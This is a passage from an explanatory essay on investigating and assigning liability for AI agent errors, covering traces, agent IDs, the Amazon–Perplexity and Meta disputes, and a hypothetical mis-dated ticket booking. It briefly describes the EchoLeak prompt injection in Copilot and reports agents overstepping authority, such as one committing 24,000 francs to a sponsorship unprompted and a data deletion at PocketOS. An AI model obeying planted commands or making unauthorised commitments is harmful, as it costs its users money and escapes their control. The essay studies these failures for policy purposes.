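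Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, to show how much public reports leave out. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish commands hidden in an email from the user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the email, the model's reasoning and the record of Microsoft's changes to find out. Clearer labels on untrusted text might help in the first case, but the second would need a change in how the model responds to such text.

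Some causes won't appear in any trace. If training made a model too likely to treat two similar names as the same person, the trace will show the model doing this but not what in the training caused it. Ezell and colleagues therefore also want developers to keep records of training data and methods, and to give investigators access to the same version of the model when an incident is serious enough.

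### Privacy

The inputs that made the largest difference in Chen and colleagues' tests are also the most private part of a trace. The researchers avoided this privacy problem by recording only public test tasks in a browser with no personal history, which a company investigating a real complaint can't do.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited initial period, and for longer when an investigation requires it. They also suggest longer storage for riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the full ones.

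Redaction can remove the evidence along with the private details. A company could replace each customer number with a code that always stands for the same person. An investigator could then see that the lookup agent and the payment software used the same code, and that it was the wrong customer's. But if the company had also replaced the names, she couldn't see that both customers were called Maria Lopez, which is probably why the agent confused them. The company could ask for permission to read that part of the trace, but it would need both customers to agree.

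Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases unless the customer has kept its own trace.

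## Who should answer for an agent's error?

Tracing an error to the exact step that went wrong does not settle who should pay for the damage. In a hypothetical case, a travel company in Britain runs a booking agent on another firm's model. The developer updates the model, and the new version reads dates in American order. A customer asks for a flight to Rome on 5/6, meaning 5 June, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 6 May. By the time anyone notices, the agent has made the same mistake for 10,000 customers, who have lost an average of $300 each, or $3 million in total.

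The airline will ask whose agent placed the orders, an engineer will ask who could have prevented the mistake, and the customers will ask who must pay. The answers may differ. For example, an order can count as the customer's own in her dealings with the airline, even if the developer introduced the fault that caused it and the travel company ought to refund her.

### Tying an action to an account

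The airline's records will contain an account and a payment card, but may not show that an agent placed the order, or which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one session with one user. Existing access tokens identify only a user or a device, usually at a single service, and an account doesn't distinguish between one user's agents. A request can include an agent's name, but anyone can copy it.

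The proposed ID would combine a unique code with facts about the instance, such as which company runs it, its past incidents and which instance started it. An investigator could use that last fact to trace a sub-agent's order back to the agent that delegated it. For the wrong tickets, the model's version would be the most useful fact, because the airline could then find every order that the updated model had placed.

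An agent's ID doesn't by itself identify a person or company that can answer for the agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity binding" for checking who somebody is and then connecting that identity to the agent. They compare it to a car's licence plate. The name needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. The connection also doesn't make the person or company responsible for everything the agent does.

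Some companies already sign their agents' requests. OpenAI began doing this for its ChatGPT agent in 2025, using an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. For the travel company it would work like this:

1. The company creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent contacts the airline, the software around the model uses the private key to compute a signature from details of the request, such as the airline's address and the time.
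3. The airline checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anybody has altered the signed details or used a different private key.
4. The airline stores the signature with the order.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the company's private key, but not that the customer wanted the ticket. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, is meant to fill this gap with signed records of what the user authorised. A signed record of a basket containing a flight on 6 May would be good evidence against a customer who had seen the date. If she had signed only a general instruction to book a trip, the record would prove very little.

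Chan and colleagues consider three ways to abuse an ID: altering it on its way to the other party, forging one, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and signatures deal with the first two, and tying the ID to each message helps with the third. These measures don't help if someone has taken over the genuine agent with planted text, because its requests will still have valid signatures.

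According to the April review *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard yet covers the full lifecycle of a delegation. An airline may therefore be able to identify the travel company, but the path from the customer to a sub-agent may be recorded only in that company's logs. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that the company that controls the logs keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals. If records are missing or selective, courts could assume that what was left out would have hurt the company's case. This seems sensible, because otherwise a company could protect itself by recording less.

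### Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta

Identifying an agent also lets a shop turn it away, which gives some companies a reason not to identify theirs. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity chose not to include the line of text that would have identified the agent to Amazon.

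Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* traces her reasoning to a 2016 case involving Facebook, in which the court held that a platform can shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords. Perplexity appealed, and the order never took effect.

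On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It found that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user's browser contacted Amazon, so in the court's view the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They ruled only on access under these laws, not on whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions in other ways. In September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

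The ruling is good for Perplexity but may be less good for users. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal position users are in if they are the ones who act. A footnote in the ruling leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, which its customers have accepted. Goldman also expects courts to look closely at how much the provider does. At some point, which nobody has defined, the provider would be doing enough to count as the one who acts.

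The technical design could therefore matter a great deal. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Meta says its agent Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine. If that machine is on Meta's servers, Meta's computers contact Amazon directly, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not apply. A user could give both products the same request and be the legal actor with only one of them. Where the agent runs would be a poor basis for deciding who pays for a mistake, even if it may be a workable one for applying a law against hacking.

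Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, on 20 September 2026, a spokesperson said in The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Meta had already declined a request to remove Amazon from the app. Amazon argues that an app which buys from other businesses should operate openly and accept their refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon complains Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Amazon says its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. It also says Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves anything Muse sends online.

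On the other side, the account belongs to the shopper, who chose the agent to use it for her. Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse agents. Its adverts bring in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent can skip them, as UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent access to store* points out. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competitor.

Both concerns are reasonable, and a rule could address both by requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting the reasons a large shop may refuse them. Without such a limit, agents that identify themselves honestly would be the easiest to block. Chan and colleagues suggest a gentler incentive, in which services admit agents without IDs but may limit how often they act.

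Neither dispute is over. Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in September that relies more on contract law. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Five days after the hearing, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the two companies were negotiating.

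### The user's share

The case for holding users responsible is that they choose the agent, set its task and accept its terms. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), if someone has ChatGPT draft a contract and the contract contains errors, a court will probably hold the user responsible rather than OpenAI. Holding users responsible gives them a reason to write clear instructions and check the results. It also lets an airline rely on an agent's order without investigating what the buyer meant.

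This argument is convincing in the case of the wrong tickets only if the customer had a fair chance to notice the error. If a prompt showed "Thursday 6 May" and she approved it, she should probably bear some of the loss. But if she had preapproved flights under $400, the agent would have bought the ticket without asking her. She wrote the date as she always had, it had worked the month before, and nobody told her about the update.

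*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies a similar difficulty in British negligence law, where liability depends on whether a person could have foreseen the harm. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction, and its user can't foresee them all. The paper adds that users may become easier to blame as the risks become better known. That could happen with dates too, but it would still be wasteful to make 10,000 people guard against a fault that one company could have tested for.

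### The deployer's share

The travel company chose to let the agent buy non-refundable tickets, and it earns money from each booking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a legal argument for holding such a company responsible, using the example of a government department in India. The department configures the agent, gives it credentials and presents it to the public as acting for the department. A language model can't consent to be anyone's legal agent, but according to the paper, courts will probably treat it as the department's instrument and the department as bound by what the model does.

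This reasoning is less clear for a personal agent, because the user also supplies credentials and the agent appears to act for her. The airline could say that the user is bound by the booking, while the user could say that the travel company is responsible for the error. Both could be right, since the airline's claim is about the contract for the flight and the user's is about the quality of the booking service.

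The travel company could have tested the model, which weakens its best defence, that it didn't build the model and can't inspect it. About 36% of the dates in a year (132) become a different valid date when the day and month are swapped. If the new version misread all of these, ten test bookings on random dates would have had about a 99% chance of revealing the fault. The company could also have had ordinary software convert dates before the model received them.

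This defence would be much stronger if the fault were rarer. If the agent misread one date in 10,000, a small company might need months to notice. The defence would also be stronger if the developer had changed the model without warning, or had given the company no way to keep the old version while it tested the new one.

### The developer's share

Only the developer can change the model, and fixing the model protects the customers of every company that uses it. If each deployer paid for its own losses, thousands might have to discover the same fault separately. The developer also knew when it was releasing an update, and the travel company may not have.

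*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a product's design prevents a user from seeing what its sub-agents are doing, the developer shouldn't be able to escape liability by saying that the user failed to stop them. It accepts that a malicious instruction could shift the blame to the user, though the developer might still be partly liable for a tool that was so easy to exploit.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions unjust enrichment and product liability for a defective design as two legal routes against developers. Under unjust enrichment, a court could make a company give up profits it had made unfairly at other people's expense. This would recover little of the $3 million the ticket buyers lost. If the developer made a profit of two cents on each booking, it would have to give up only $200.

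The developer can reply that it sells a general model to companies it knows little about, and that in the United States 5/6 means 6 May. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* explains that the law can usually assign responsibility if the user controlled the result or the manufacturer could foresee the harm, but that agents weaken both control and foreseeability. Some scholars answer that the developer only has to foresee the general kind of failure. Yao agrees that this helps to establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide the fault between several parties.

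A developer should foresee that an agent may confuse British and American dates, because the problem is old. But making the developer pay for every resulting loss would raise prices for all its customers, including those who test carefully.

### The tool provider's share

The airline sold 10,000 tickets through an interface where purchases took effect immediately. After the deletion at PocketOS, Railway protected all its customers by adding a delay, and an airline could do the same by allowing free cancellation for a short period. US rules already require airlines to let people either hold or cancel a booking without charge for 24 hours, if they book at least a week before the flight. With a right to cancel, a travel company that noticed the fault within a day could have reversed nearly all the purchases.

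The airline issued exactly the tickets that were ordered. Non-refundable tickets are cheaper because the buyer takes the risk of a mistake, and other passengers would eventually pay if the airline refunded every mistake. The airline has a weaker case for keeping the money if somebody reported the error weeks before the flight and it resold the seats, because it would then be paid twice.

### Dividing the loss by the record

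Yao proposes that courts look at the harmful step in the log instead of picking one party to answer for the whole incident. Courts would ask whether the user had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether that step stayed within the permissions granted. They would also ask whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding.

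Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor to achieve a result, without controlling how, is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. By this reasoning, Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the sponsorship, so liability could fall on the companies that let an agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or confirmation.

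The comparison between an AI agent and a human contractor has two weaknesses. A contractor can pay for his own mistakes, but software has no money, so holding a company liable instead needs a further reason. The contractor rule also mainly covers injuries to other people. If a human travel agent with authority to buy a ticket gets the date wrong, the customer may still be bound to the airline and have to recover her money from the travel agent.

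That suggests a workable arrangement for the 10,000 tickets. The travel company refunds its customers first, because they know who it is, it has the traces, and ten test bookings would probably have revealed the fault. It then recovers part of the money from the developer. Different facts would change the shares:

| Change to the facts | Who should bear more of the loss |
|---|---|
| The customer approved a prompt with the date written out in full | The customer |
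| The developer had warned about dates, and the travel company ignored it | The travel company |
| The developer changed the model without notice | The developer |
| The airline refused to cancel and then resold the seats | The airline |

### What courts and lawmakers have decided

*AI Identity* says that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. General law still applies to them, and the best-known decision on a similar mistake is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The decision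 supports holding deployers responsible, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a company's wrong statement about its own fares, whereas the booking agent made a purchase from somebody else.

Mobley v. Workday could extend responsibility to software suppliers. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools, used by many employers, discriminated against him as a job applicant. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, meaning someone legally acting for them, because the employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday. In May 2025 the court allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. The court didn't decide in either order whether Workday had discriminated. Its reasoning depends on discrimination law, so it wouldn't automatically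 apply to a supplier whose model buys the wrong ticket.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and blame other parties, so the travel company and the developer can still blame each other for the wrong tickets.

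Electronic-contract law mostly favours the airline. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A related rule can release an individual from a mistake she makes while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. It is unclear whether this rule would cover a mistake by her own agent, and an airline's final confirmation page would probably count as a chance to correct it. Courts may also release a buyer from a mistake if the seller knew or should have known about it. An airline could hardly spot one wrong date, but it might have to investigate after 10,000 similar complaints.

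The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, including a defect introduced by an update it controls. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some difficult cases, presume that a product was defective or caused the damage.

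However, the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A family whose agent deleted its photo album might have a claim, but PocketOS would not, because its data was professional. The buyer of a wrong ticket wouldn't have a claim either, because the loss is purely financial. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove under national law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

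The most prominent 2026 ruling on agents, the Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity, concerned access to a website. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) notes that the decision left room for claims in contract and in tort, the branch of law that covers careless harm. None of these rulings or laws directly settles who pays when a personal agent buys something its user didn't want.

### Duties to report incidents

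Lawmakers have started to require reports of serious failures, though their thresholds are far above a wrong ticket.

| Law | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for the widest incidents | In practice, once the postponed high-risk rules begin in December 2027 |
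| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Certain critical incidents, such as death or injury after a loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

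SB 53 also requires a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm. It defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The wrong tickets cost 0.3% of that amount. A booking agent is also unlikely to be a high-risk system under EU law. The travel company could therefore refund the customers who complained and say nothing to the rest, unless a consumer law required more.

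These duties also depend on a company finding the incident, which can take months. They mostly apply to developers and providers, although the travel company or the airline might notice the problem first.

On 30 September 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. It might lead to better practices, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the commission to obtain refunds for consumers in court.

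### Contract terms and insurance

Contracts can move a loss onto the user even if a court would otherwise put it on the company. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited the company's liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. The terms also required most US users to settle disputes through individual arbitration rather than in court. Consumer law overrides such terms in some places, but a user would have to know that and be willing to challenge the terms.

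Deployers face similar limits. Suppose the travel company pays the developer $500,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. Even if the developer were entirely at fault, the travel company would have to cover $2.5 million of the refunds itself. A small company might go bankrupt before paying, leaving customers with valid claims but no one to collect from.

Insurance could pay in that case, but insurers have been withdrawing some of the cover businesses might have expected. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Specialist cover is also appearing. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

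Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because copies of one model fail together. An insurer with 1,000 travel companies as customers can normally expect a few to claim each year. If they all use the same model, one update can make them all claim in the same week. The insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on one model, or charge less to companies that release updates in stages. To do either, it would need to know reliably which model each agent runs on, which is another use for agent IDs.

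### Losses too small to claim

People with small losses usually have no practical way to recover them, even if the law is on their side. Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees alone, for a claim of several hundred dollars. Someone who overpays $90 for electricity because of her agent's bad comparison won't find a case worth bringing, and she probably won't know she has overpaid. A group claim would spread the costs, but terms that require individual arbitration can prevent one.

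A company's liability cap may not apply to people who never accepted its terms. For example, if a user's agent gives another parent the wrong day for a carpool, that parent may lose an afternoon's pay. But courts are often reluctant to award money for a purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and this one would be too small to justify a lawsuit. Lost time and embarrassment usually go uncompensated too.

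A company that pays only those who claim has little reason to prevent such losses. If 1% of the 10,000 ticket buyers get their money back, the travel company pays $30,000 for a fault that cost its customers $3 million. Releasing the update to 1% of customers first would have limited the fault to 100 tickets, but with so few claims, it would have saved the company only $29,700. If the company had to refund everyone, the same precaution would have saved it $2.97 million.

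A simple remedy would be automatic refunds. Once a company confirmed that a fault had affected some customers, it would search its traces for everyone else affected and pay them without waiting for claims. This would work well when an agent bought something for the wrong date, because software can compare each customer's request with the purchase. It would be harder for bad advice, where someone has to work out what the customer would otherwise have done. Automatic refunds could also discourage a company from looking for faults, so outsiders would have to check its records.

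A court ruling on a claim like the ticket buyers' would settle part of the dispute, especially if the customer sued both the travel company and the developer and the court had the full log. Such a ruling may never come, because the companies can refund the one customer who sues. Lawmakers could instead set a default rule and let businesses divide the cost among themselves by contract.

Evidence could help lawmakers choose a liability rule. The new EU directive will make companies liable when their agents destroy private data, but not when the agents buy the wrong thing. If deletions by agents fell much faster in Europe than mistaken purchases did, and faster than deletions elsewhere, that would suggest liability makes developers more careful. Companies would have to publish comparable failure counts before anyone could check this. The counts would not settle whether a customer who approved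 a clearly worded prompt deserves her money back, because people disagree about how much care users should take.
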